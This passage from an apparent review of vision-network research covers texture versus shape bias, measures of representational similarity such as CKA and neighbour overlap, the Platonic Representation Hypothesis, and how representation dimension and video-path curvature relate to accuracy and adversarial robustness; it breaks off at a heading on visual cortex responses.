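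A more likely cause is that the network learns patterns specific to the original dataset. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. These networks' accuracy differed less between CIFAR-10 and its remake than the accuracy of networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Some difference remained, which suggests that the remake is also somewhat harder for current networks.

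Results from one small ResNet-18 don't rule out forgetting as a cause in much larger pretrained networks. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang and Cheung (2024) fine-tuned networks on small datasets and found that methods for reducing forgetting helped preserve robustness. CLIP models pretrained on the largest datasets lost the most robustness and ended up less robust than models pretrained on smaller datasets. The supervised networks they tested did not show this pattern.

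### A cat with elephant skin

Accuracy can also fall under shift because a network relies on cues that the shift changes. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on an object's shape or on its surface texture. They used a style-transfer program to combine the shape from one image with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 categories. The shape-bias score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

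shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. Of the four networks in the main comparison, AlexNet, an old network with low accuracy, came closest to people at 42.9%, followed by GoogLeNet at 31.2%, ResNet-50 at 22.1% and VGG-16 at 17.2%.

The images and the way people gave their answers may exaggerate the difference between people and networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture often covers more of the image than the shape does. They also note that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the first problem directly by removing the texture from the background and gradually restoring it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in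 proportion.

The score also doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two networks that both have a shape bias of 80%, although one recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures and the other recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues therefore measured each cue separately, using images in which one cue was clear and the other largely absent. On these images, a ResNet-50 with basic training had almost no preference, with a texture score of 49% instead of the 77% it got on the original images. This balance also depends on the classes the researchers chose, so it doesn't show that the network relies on the two cues equally in ordinary photographs.

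### Shape bias in larger networks

ViT-22B had a shape bias of 87% on the original test, the highest recorded for a vision network at the time. Most networks scored between 20% and 30%. The texture preference found in the four older networks therefore reverses in at least one much stronger network.

Image resolution cannot explain most of this change. Dehghani and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-22B at 224, 384 and 560 pixels, and all three versions had a higher shape bias than any earlier network. The 87% came from the 384-pixel version. The effects of size and data are harder to separate, because the network had 22 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 billion images.

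Changing the training data can change a network's shape bias even when the dataset is no larger. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures of the ImageNet training images with the styles of random paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. This dataset was designed to make texture useless, so a larger dataset would not necessarily have the same effect.

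Scores also do not rise steadily with size in newer models. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that describe images or answer questions about them. Using a larger language component raised or lowered the score by a few percent, and the largest models did not have the highest scores. One version of InstructBLIP scored 68.2%, while GPT-4V had one of the lowest scores in the study.

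Kim and colleagues tested three transformers from OpenCLIP, a family of CLIP models, and three from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. In the original test, only one of the OpenCLIP networks showed a significant preference for shape. With the separated cues, all six networks preferred shape. Within each family, the more accurate networks recognised both shape and texture better.

### Does relying on shape make a network more robust?

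The ResNet-50 trained on painted images coped better with almost every distortion Geirhos and colleagues tried, including noise and reduced contrast, but not with blur. Its accuracy on normal images fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on a mixture of painted and normal images, then fine-tuning on normal ones, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

This makes a benefit from shape plausible, but the painted images also trained the network to give the same answer despite large changes in local detail, which could protect it from noise whether or not it used shape. Taori and colleagues included networks with this kind of training in their comparison and found that methods designed to improve robustness generally gave little or no benefit on natural shifts.

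ViT-22B has high shape bias and high accuracy on shifted images, but it is also more accurate in general. Its three versions don't show a simple link between shape bias and robustness either. The 224-pixel version was the most robust in the tests used to compare networks with people, but the 384-pixel version had the record shape bias.

On the original images, the relation between shape bias and ordinary accuracy changes direction with the choice of networks. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate networks were biased toward texture when only the training of a ResNet-50 varied, but toward shape when only the architecture varied. With the separated cues, accuracy rose with shape bias in both comparisons.

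A network can even get a high shape-bias score on the original test because it has become worse. As Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of the numbers stored in ResNets from 32 bits to 2, accuracy fell and shape bias rose. Tests that separated the two cues showed that the networks had become worse at recognising both shape and texture. To find out whether shape itself brings robustness, researchers could compare networks with equal ordinary accuracy and test whether those that recognise shapes better are also more accurate on shifted data.

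## Do stronger networks represent the same things in the same way?

If networks converge on one representation as they improve, a finding about the geometry of one good network should hold in the others. Researchers have claimed such convergence for adversarially robust networks and, more broadly, for large models trained on different kinds of data. The evidence is fairly good that strong networks come to agree on which inputs are close together. It is weaker for exact distances and angles, and networks with similar representations can still give different answers. (The class arrangement that disappeared near 100% accuracy is one respect in which networks became less alike as they improved.)

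### Two ways to compare representations

Researchers compare two networks by running the same inputs through both and comparing how each one arranges them. Comparing the networks number by number would be pointless, because they can hold the same information in different positions.

For n inputs, let R be a table with a row for each input and a column for each number in the first network's representation, and let R′ be the corresponding table for the second network. After subtracting the average from every column, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

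CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ × ‖R′ᵀR′‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The table R′ᵀR shows how strongly each number in one network rises and falls with each number in the other. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant does not change the score.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the distances. For each input, we find the k other inputs that are closest to it in each network. If the two lists are S and S′, the overlap is

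|S ∩ S′| / k, averaged over all inputs

The two measures can disagree completely. If networks A and B each represent an image by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows of this table.

| Network | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Truck 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 101 | 103 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 100 | 103 | 101 |

Both networks place the cats far from the trucks, so CKA is 0.999. But no image has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap for k = 1 is zero. CKA can also be low when the overlap is high. For example, network C could place two cats at 0 and 1, two dogs at 10 and 11, and two trucks at 100 and 101, while network D swaps the positions of the dogs and trucks. Every image keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is 1, but CKA is 0.11.

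A high CKA doesn't guarantee that two networks rely on the same features either. In *a better index of similarity*, Haydn Jones imagines one network with a neuron that detects cat ears and another with a neuron that detects cat tails. Most photographs that show one also show the other, so the two neurons respond to the same images and CKA is high. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that measures based on correlated activity cannot determine what a representation is about.

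### Do robust networks become alike?

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, use altered images to separate features that normally occur together. They start with a photograph from one class, such as a toucan, and adjust its pixels until the network's representation matches that of a photograph from another class, such as a cat. This adds only the features that the network uses. With the tail-detecting network, the result would be a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear-detecting neuron would not respond to it. The researchers then measure how similar the networks' representations of these altered images are.

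For nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the average CKA, a measure of how similar their representations are, was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on inverted ones. But similarity between architectures rose with adversarial robustness. Jones and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations, whatever their architecture. This is the modified universality hypothesis. The original holds that all networks trained for the same task are much alike. If the modified hypothesis is right, studying one robust network could reveal a good deal about other robust networks.

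Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed the same method in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They found high similarity between adversarially trained ResNets and VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the hypothesis more widely. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, seven on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes. The networks had trained against perturbations of limited overall length, with budgets up to 3, or 1 on CIFAR-10. Each comparison was between networks trained with the same budget on the same dataset, and used the last representation before the class scores. The researchers applied four measures:

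- linear CKA
- Procrustes similarity, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the distance that remains
- Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different neighbours in the two lists together (with five of ten shared, it is 5/15, or 0.33)
- representation topology divergence, which compares the topology of the two sets of points

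On ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness by all these measures, so the original result did not depend on CKA. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness on ordinary images. With inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets, as Nanda and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10. More robust networks therefore seem to respond more similarly to the features they use, but they do not always represent ordinary photographs more similarly.

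The two failures may have different causes. Similarity was already high on ImageNet100, so it had less room to rise. On CIFAR-10 it was low, and many of the networks were only modestly accurate. Their clean accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 94.2% with ordinary training, and from 57.5% to 86.1% at the largest budget. Some of the largest networks were among the least accurate, which suggests that the training recipe did not suit them. CIFAR-10 networks that were all trained equally well might show the trend.

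### Similar representations, different answers

Klabunde and colleagues also compared the networks' answers and found that more robust networks agreed with each other less often on ordinary images. If robust networks were universal, two of them should usually choose the same class, right or wrong.

Robust networks' lower accuracy gives them more opportunities to disagree but doesn't force their agreement down. At the largest ImageNet budget, a ResNet-50 had 62.8% clean accuracy and a wider version had 66.9%. They could have agreed on 95.9% of images if they had made the same mistakes wherever possible. The observed agreement was well below upper limits like this one. Agreement did rise relative to the range between the lowest and highest possible values, though the researchers consider the lowest value unrealistic.

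Differences in representation did not explain why the networks classified some images differently. For the most robust ImageNet networks, CKA and the other two global similarity measures were higher on these images than on those the networks classified the same way. Jaccard similarity was lower, but by less than one neighbour out of ten. The remaining possible explanation was the final layer.

To test this, the researchers replaced each robust network's final layer with a new one and trained only that layer for 30 epochs. Agreement rose above that of both the original robust networks and the ordinary ones, except in pairs that included ResNet-18. The increase is hard to attribute to accuracy, because the new layers were less accurate than the originals, which would normally reduce agreement. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the representations may become similar only late in training,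 leaving the original final layers too little time to settle on similar solutions. Retraining the final layer is only a partial fix, because the networks also lost some robustness.

### Do capable models converge across kinds of data?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much broader claim that as models become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text.

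Their first experiment compared 78 vision models by checking which ten of 1,000 photographs each model placed nearest to each photograph. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to one another. The researchers summarise this as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". If that is true in general, findings from a single modest network may describe that network's particular weakness. However, 60 of the 78 models were small or medium ResNets trained on dozens of different datasets, many of them synthetic, so the weaker models may have differed from one another because their training data did.

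To compare vision and language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The overlap measures whether images that the vision model represents similarly have captions that the language model represents similarly. Language models that predicted text better had higher overlap with vision models. Language models with higher overlap also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

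The highest overlap was only 0.16, so on average the two models shared 1.6 of ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong similarity obscured by noise or major differences still to be explained.

They offer several reasons to expect convergence. A larger model is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. Training also favours simple solutions, which limits the choice further. They add a proof for an idealised world in which every observation, whether an image or a sentence, identifies exactly one event. Certain models that learn which observations occur together then end up with representations f that satisfy

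f(a) · f(b) = ln[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. The right-hand side depends only on the events, so an image model and a text model would learn the same overlaps. Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, which breaks the assumption. In line with this, more detailed captions increased the measured similarity.

### Wider models look more alike by chance

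*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. The CKA score expected by chance grows with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. For two tables of independent random numbers, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 dimensions and 0.5 for 1,024. Real representations vary less evenly across their dimensions, which lowers the chance score, but wider models can still score higher even when their representations are unrelated. The chance score for nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared, and does not depend on width.

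Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so the highest score tends to be larger by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs, so that each image goes with a random caption, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They take the score that only 5% of shuffled analyses exceed, τ, and rescale the real score s:

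calibrated score = max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 )

A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on global geometry, and they describe this as a refinement of the original hypothesis rather than a refutation. A correlation of 0.45 leaves room for some global convergence, although they found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size.

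### How fine is the agreement?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the evidence from neighbours too. It shows that overlap on 1,024 pairs captures only coarse structure. In a collection that small, the ten nearest neighbours of a photographed spaniel may be other animals. In a collection of a million, they might be other spaniels in similar poses, and it is much harder for two networks to agree on those. Similarity collapsed as the collection grew unless the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion, from ten in 1,024 to nearly 10,000 in a million. Similarity also fell when images and captions did not match one to one.

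*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a test that requires distances in different models to match with increasing precision. The table gives the average correlation between model capacity and similarity.

| Structure compared | Capacity varied | Loosest requirement | Strictest requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Language model | 0.735 | 0.293 |
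| Local | Vision model | 0.775 | 0.363 |
| Global | Language model | 0.645 | 0.128 |
| Global | Vision model | 0.850 | −0.174 |

A stricter requirement naturally lowers every similarity score, but that alone would leave the correlations unchanged, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Larger models therefore agree more on rough structure without clearly agreeing more on precise distances. (The study warns against reading the negative value as a general decline with size.)

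The preference for local structure may not hold for every kind of data. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) studies models of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. It finds that more capable EEG models have greater global similarity to language models, but that local similarity has no consistent relation to capability. It also finds that more capable EEG models are more similar to one another, but leaves open whether size alone has that effect.

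Even models with very similar representations can differ in ability. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares three families of language models, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4, trained on the same text. Neighbour overlap between the families grew with model size and exceeded 0.7, against a chance value of 0.01. But across 74 pairs of models, those with more similar representations tended to differ more in how well they retrieved information (a correlation of 0.48, or 0.30 after correcting for size). The study attributes these gaps to how each design gives the model access to earlier text, which representational similarity does not measure.

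### When width makes little difference

Most of these comparisons mix differences in size, design and data. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, changed only the width. They found that sufficiently wide networks learn in nearly the same way, as long as the training setup makes the widths comparable.

How much a network's features change during training depends on how its output is scaled. Suppose that a network adds up the activity of N units and multiplies the sum by 1/√N, and that training has to change the output by 1. Each unit then needs to change by only 1/√N, because N × 1/√N × 1/√N = 1. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01. With this scaling, wider networks change their features less, and an infinitely wide one would not learn new features at all. If the network multiplies the sum by 1/N instead, each unit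 has to change by 1 at every width.

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, extends this idea to whole networks by adjusting the starting weights and learning rates to the width. Vyas and colleagues used μP throughout and, in their main experiments, avoided or limited repeating training data. The width at which networks became nearly consistent depended on the task.

| Task | Training | Width needed |
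|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes with heavy augmentation | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | One pass | About 4,000 |

These widths are realistic, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. At large widths, the networks had similar losses throughout training and gave similar scores to individual test inputs. Their internal activations and attention patterns also became more alike. CKA, one of the similarity measures used, can rise with width by chance, but agreement on individual test inputs does not.

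### Where narrow networks depart

On ImageNet and language, the narrower networks followed the wider ones early in training and then fell behind. Averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removed the part of the difference that came from random starting weights, but the average still performed worse than one wide network. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a result averaged over many seeds describes a wider network.

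Vyas and colleagues trace the remaining gap to the speed at which a network learns different parts of a task. In a simplified model, the loss after time t is

Σ cₖ² e^(−2λₖt)

where cₖ is the size of part k and λₖ sets how fast the network learns it. Width hardly changed the speeds, but in narrow networks more of the task fell into the slow parts. The researchers found a similar pattern in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-5m.

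After a fixed amount of training, the loss closely followed C/N^β + D, where N is the width and C, β and D are fitted constants. β differed between tasks and was far from the value of 1 that theory predicts near infinite width. To estimate how far a narrow network falls short on a task, an experimenter would therefore need to measure the loss at several widths on that task.

Training on repeated data also weakened the consistency. After many passes over 200,000 images, training losses still differed even between wide networks, although test performance converged. With 50,000 images and half the labels wrong, some averaged groups of narrow networks did better than groups of wider ones. Many of the small classifiers discussed earlier saw the same images hundreds of times, so the consistency result does not directly apply to them. The networks compared also had equal training, whereas developers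 often train larger models for longer.

### Which similarity a finding needs

Neighbour overlap between two networks is enough to apply a finding about coarse grouping from one to the other, such as that a network represents cats closer to dogs than to trucks. The evidence that capable models converge is also best for coarse grouping. A weak vision model may still group images differently, so it is safer to apply such a finding from one strong model to another than from a weak model to a strong one.

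Findings about interference require a much closer match between networks, because interference depends on the angles between directions. High neighbour overlap is not enough, since networks C and D have perfect overlap but arrange their classes differently. A high CKA is not enough either, because directions with little variation hardly affect it. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each has a second, unrelated direction with variance 1. Their CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, yet an attacker might exploit the second direction in one network and find nothing like it in the other. To show that a particular pattern of interference carries over, researchers have to compare the feature or class directions themselves, as Stevinson and colleagues did across seeds.

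Inverted images are the more relevant test for findings about which features a network uses, and on them robust networks became more alike on all three datasets. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the final layer and on inputs unlike ordinary photographs, so similarity on clean images is weak evidence that two networks share a vulnerability. Comparing their answers to the same attacked images tests this directly.

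A finding about how a network learns can hold for a wider one if both develop in the same way during training. Results from Vyas and colleagues make this reasonable to expect for networks trained with μP on mostly fresh data, once they are wide enough for the task. They did not test adversarial robustness, so a narrow network that matches a wide one on clean images may still differ from it under attack.

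## Do links between geometry and performance continue to hold in stronger networks?

Researchers often reduce a network's geometry to one number, such as the dimension of its representations, and plot it against accuracy or robustness across many networks. A clear trend may offer an easy way to predict how well another network will perform, but it describes only the networks on the plot. One such trend has held for both small colour photographs and ImageNet, others depend on the task or the training method, and two comparisons with human and monkey vision reversed as networks became more accurate.

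### Counting the dimensions in use

Suppose we run many images through a network and collect their representations. They vary most along one direction, next most along another at right angles to it, and so on. The variances along these directions, from largest to smallest, form the eigenvalue spectrum λ₁, λ₂, and so on. A common summary is the participation ratio,

d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d equals k. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, d is 10²/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one of them. (Unlike the number of effective features, d can never exceed the number of neurons.)

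Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured d in 52 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The networks came from 13 design families, with 1.2 million to 306 million parameters and accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. In the final representation, d correlated with accuracy at 0.50 for ImageNet images and 0.64 for CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks tend to be more accurate, so Yadav controlled for the logarithm of the parameter count, and the correlations rose to 0.67 and 0.75.

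The analysis controlled only for parameter count. The sample mixes old designs with newer ones such as ConvNeXt, which usually come with better training recipes, and a better recipe could raise both d and accuracy. Networks from the same family also resemble one another, so the 52 points provide less evidence than 52 independent networks would.

The direction of the link also depends on the task. Yadav fine-tuned eight language models to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the more accurate models had a lower d (correlation −0.96). Neural collapse may explain this. With k equally common classes, fully collapsed representations vary equally along k − 1 directions, so d is k − 1. The table compares k − 1 with the d of the least and most accurate models in three of Yadav's experiments.

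| Task | Classes | d after full collapse | d, least accurate model | d, most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative text | 2 | 1 | 4.4 (83.5% accuracy) | 1.3 (95.3%) |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 3 | 2 | 5.2 (65.5%) | 1.9 (81.8%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 1.9 (84.0%) | 4.2 (95.3%) |

In each row, the more accurate model has a d closer to the collapsed value, whether higher or lower. The idea that d moves toward this value as accuracy improves is an inference from the published figures, and one result does not fit. A ResNet-18 with 86.8% accuracy in another of Yadav's experiments had a d of 9.8, while a ResNet-18 with 94.4% accuracy had a d of only 4.1, though the two experiments may have measured different layers. If the inference is right, a rising d on a ten-class task should level off near 9, however much stronger the networks become.

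Yadav also argues that the link is causal. Adding noise to the internal activations of three CIFAR-10 networks raised d and lowered accuracy, and the two changes correlated at −0.94. But noise directly damages the information in a representation, so accuracy would fall whether or not d mattered. The sizes of the changes don't match well either. In a ResNet-18, d rose by 219 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points, while in a DenseNet, d rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. When Yadav lowered d by keeping only the 16 strongest of the ResNet-18's 512 directions, accuracy hardly changed.

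### A spectrum borrowed from mice

An older claim is about the shape of the whole spectrum. Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice and found that the nth largest variance was roughly proportional to 1/n. With 1,000 directions, a flat spectrum gives a d of 1,000, a 1/n spectrum about 34, and a 1/n² spectrum about 2.5. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that 1/n is a compromise. If the variances fall off too slowly, tiny changes in an image can move the representation a long way, and if they fall off too fast, the representation loses detail.

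Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020), in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, trained small MNIST classifiers with a penalty that pushed their spectra towards 1/n. In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons, the penalty clearly improved robustness to a one-step attack and to 40 steps of PGD, although training included no attacked images. In a network with three hidden layers, the penalty helped only when applied to all three. In a small convolutional network, applying it to the last hidden layer was enough.

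These results came from three seeds each. The attacks follow the gradient, so gradient masking may explain part of the gain. The researchers also found that robustness doesn't require a 1/n spectrum. Networks trained with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient did not have 1/n spectra, yet they were more robust to attack than networks trained with the spectral penalty.

This evidence supports the claim only for small digit classifiers, and the method is hard to extend because each batch must contain more images than the widest layer has units. Nassar and colleagues used 1.5 times as many. The early layers of a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 produce 65,536 values per image, so the same ratio would require batches of about 98,000 images, nearly twice the size of the training set. Testing the claim in a stronger network would require a less demanding way to control the spectrum, or a comparison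 of spectra among networks that are already robust.

### Everything a network accepts as a cat

Dimension can also describe a set of inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) considered the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including images that no camera would produce. They sampled this set in three steps.

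1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Change the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the probability of the class.
3. Stop when the probability passes 90%, and keep the image.

They then computed the participation ratio of the collected images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so d cannot exceed 3,072.

| Images | Robust accuracy of the network | d |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by an ordinary wide ResNet | 0% | about 3,060 |
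| Accepted by an early adversarially trained network | 43.2% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | above 70% | about 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | not applicable | about 10 |

Across 18 networks, those with lower dimension (d) tended to have higher robust accuracy. The same trend appeared among robust ImageNet networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, so it extends beyond small images. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 had a d above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Pretraining on a very large collection did not by itself shrink the set. For a CLIP model, the images that closely matched a description had a d above 135,000, even when the description was a string of random letters.

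Salvatore and colleagues explain the link by distance. In a simplified model, the accepted set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and the expected squared distance to it from a random image is at least

(D − d)/6

With D = 3,072, this is about 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060. If the cat images fill nearly the whole space, every dog image has a cat image close by, and an attacker needs only a small change to reach it.

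Even for the most robust networks, d is about 25 times as high as for photographs. A second estimate of dimension, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gives at least 150 for these networks and about 24 for photographs. Most of the images these networks accept still look like noise to a person. The exceptions come from classes with an unusually low dimension. In a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the sampled horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, and d for those classes was 140, 133 and 80.

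However, part of this correlation comes from the sampling method, which starts from random noise that already fills all 3,072 dimensions. When a network is easy to fool, a tiny change takes the noise past 90%, so the collected images are still almost pure noise and their d is close to the maximum. A robust network requires a larger change, which gives the images more of a common pattern and lowers d. The measured dimension therefore partly measures how easily the network can be fooled. Collecting accepted images by a method that doesn't start from noise would show how much of the trend remains.

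The 90% threshold adds to the problem because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give more than 95%. The images that pass the threshold are therefore unusually extreme for a robust network but typical for an ordinary one. The comparison with people is also uneven. People can recognise cats in drawings and badly damaged pictures, so the full set of images they would accept must be more varied than the photographs in CIFAR-10, and the true gap may be smaller than 25-fold.

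The measure still holds as a description of existing defended networks, where it tracks robust accuracy on two very different datasets. This evidence gives less support to the stronger claim that networks must reach a human-like dimension before they can resist attacks.

### How straight a video runs

A video gives a network a sequence of slightly different images, and their representations form a path. The curvature of the path is the average angle between one step and the next. If xₜ is the representation of frame t, then

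vₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁

cₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

An angle of zero means the path continues straight, and 90 degrees means a right-angled turn. If a scene doesn't change but independent noise shifts the representation at every frame, the average angle is close to 120 degrees, because each step partly undoes the one before. A network that is too sensitive to tiny differences between frames should therefore have a more curved path. Earlier experiments indicated that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in raw pixels.

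Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, measured curvature in neural networks on the 12 short videos from those human experiments. The networks included AlexNet, VGG, ResNet-50 and early vision transformers, so the results are weak evidence about today's strongest models. Ordinary image classifiers generally produced paths that were more curved than the pixel paths. Adversarially trained classifiers produced straighter paths than ordinary ones, and most of them also produced straighter paths than the pixels. The adversarially trained AlexNet did not significantly reduce curvature compared with the pixels, possibly because it is too small to benefit much from adversarial training.

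Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, networks that reduced curvature more were also more accurate under attack. Within a dataset, however, networks that were more accurate on ordinary test images reduced curvature less, probably because adversarial training reduces curvature but lowers accuracy on those images. Someone who chose the network that reduced curvature most would therefore probably get an adversarially trained one rather than the one most accurate on ordinary images.

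Straightening is also linked to robustness only in some networks. Networks that ranked highest for robustness to corrupted photographs did not straighten the videos. VOneNet, whose first stage imitates the early visual cortex, did not straighten them either, although it is more robust to attack than an ordinary convolutional network. In networks that label every pixel of an image, adversarial training reduced curvature only slightly, and the videos' paths remained more curved in the network than in pixel space. Harrington and colleagues suggest that straightness helps when the right answer stays the same from frame to frame, as an object's name does, but not when the answer has to change with every movement. Curvature may therefore be useful for checking adversarially trained classifiers of a known type, but it is a poor predictor of performance in general.

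### A correct correlation and a false forecast

A trend can be accurate throughout the range sampled and still mislead about stronger networks. Suppose that some score s depends on accuracy a, in percent, according to

s = 60 + 0.4a − 0.005a²

The score rises from 63.5 at 10% accuracy to 68 at 40%, then falls to 60 at 80%. Three researchers each test networks spaced ten percentage points apart in accuracy, fit a straight line to the scores, and use it to forecast the score at 80%.

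| Accuracies tested | Correlation | Forecast at 80% | True score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 40% | 0.96 | 74.5 | 60 |
| 10% to 70% | 0 | 66 | 60 |
| 40% to 70% | −0.96 | 62.5 | 60 |

All three correlations are correct. The researcher with the weakest networks has a nearly perfect fit but the worst forecast. Testing more networks from the same range would make the estimate of 0.96 more precise but wouldn't improve the forecast. The researcher who tested the widest range might conclude that accuracy is unrelated to the score, although in this example accuracy completely determines the score.

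The scores of the weakest networks show some sign of a coming decline. They are 63.5, 66, 67.5 and 68, so each further ten points of accuracy adds less to the score than the last ten did. With real data, random differences between networks could easily hide such a slowdown. Even a clear slowdown wouldn't prove that a decline will follow, since the score could level off.

### Human judgements of similarity

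Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) found a curve of this kind in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* They used a dataset of small image patches. People had seen each original patch with two distorted versions and chosen the version closer to the original. A network picks the version whose representation is closer to the original's. Its score for each case is the share of people who made the same choice, so if four of five people chose the left version, the network gets 0.8 for choosing left and 0.2 for right.

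The score is the average multiplied by 100, and it can vary only within a narrow range. An untrained network scores 64.3, and people score only 73.9 because they often disagree with one another. Earlier work had found that more accurate networks scored higher among older networks. AlexNet had the highest score among them, 68.9.

Kumar and colleagues trained 722 ImageNet networks and found that the upward trend held only among the less accurate ones. The best scores came from networks with 20% to 40% accuracy. A ResNet-18 with 52.0% accuracy scored 68.5, while an EfficientNet-B5 with 66.3% scored 67.2. A ResNet with only six layers did better than both, at 69.1. Some shallow ResNets trained for only a few epochs reached 70.2, which matched earlier networks trained directly on the human judgements.

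These differences are small in absolute terms but not relative to the range of scores. The three-point gap between the best ResNets and EfficientNet-B5 is almost a third of the gap between an untrained network and a person.

The evidence for a reversal is unusually good because the researchers compared published networks and also varied depth, width, length of training and weight decay separately. In each case, the score first rose with accuracy and then fell, so differences between old and new designs cannot fully explain the reversal. Only label smoothing and dropout, two methods for reducing overfitting, did not show this pattern.

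The researchers trained and tested most networks on images of 64 by 64 pixels, which are harder to classify. Their ResNet-18 reached 52.0% accuracy, while the same design reaches 69.8% on images of the usual size. The peak at 20% to 40% therefore can't be compared directly with ordinary ImageNet accuracies. Networks trained on larger images showed a similar pattern, but with lower similarity scores.

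The task is also specific, since most of the distortions are low-level changes such as blur, noise and compression. The result doesn't imply that accurate networks are worse at judging whether two photographs show similar things. The researchers leave the cause of the decline open. Good classifiers have reason to ignore low-level distortions, which might explain why they judge them less like people do, but the networks' measured sensitivity to distortions did not correlate with their similarity scores. Greater reliance on fine detail did not explain the decline either.

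### Responses in the visual cortex

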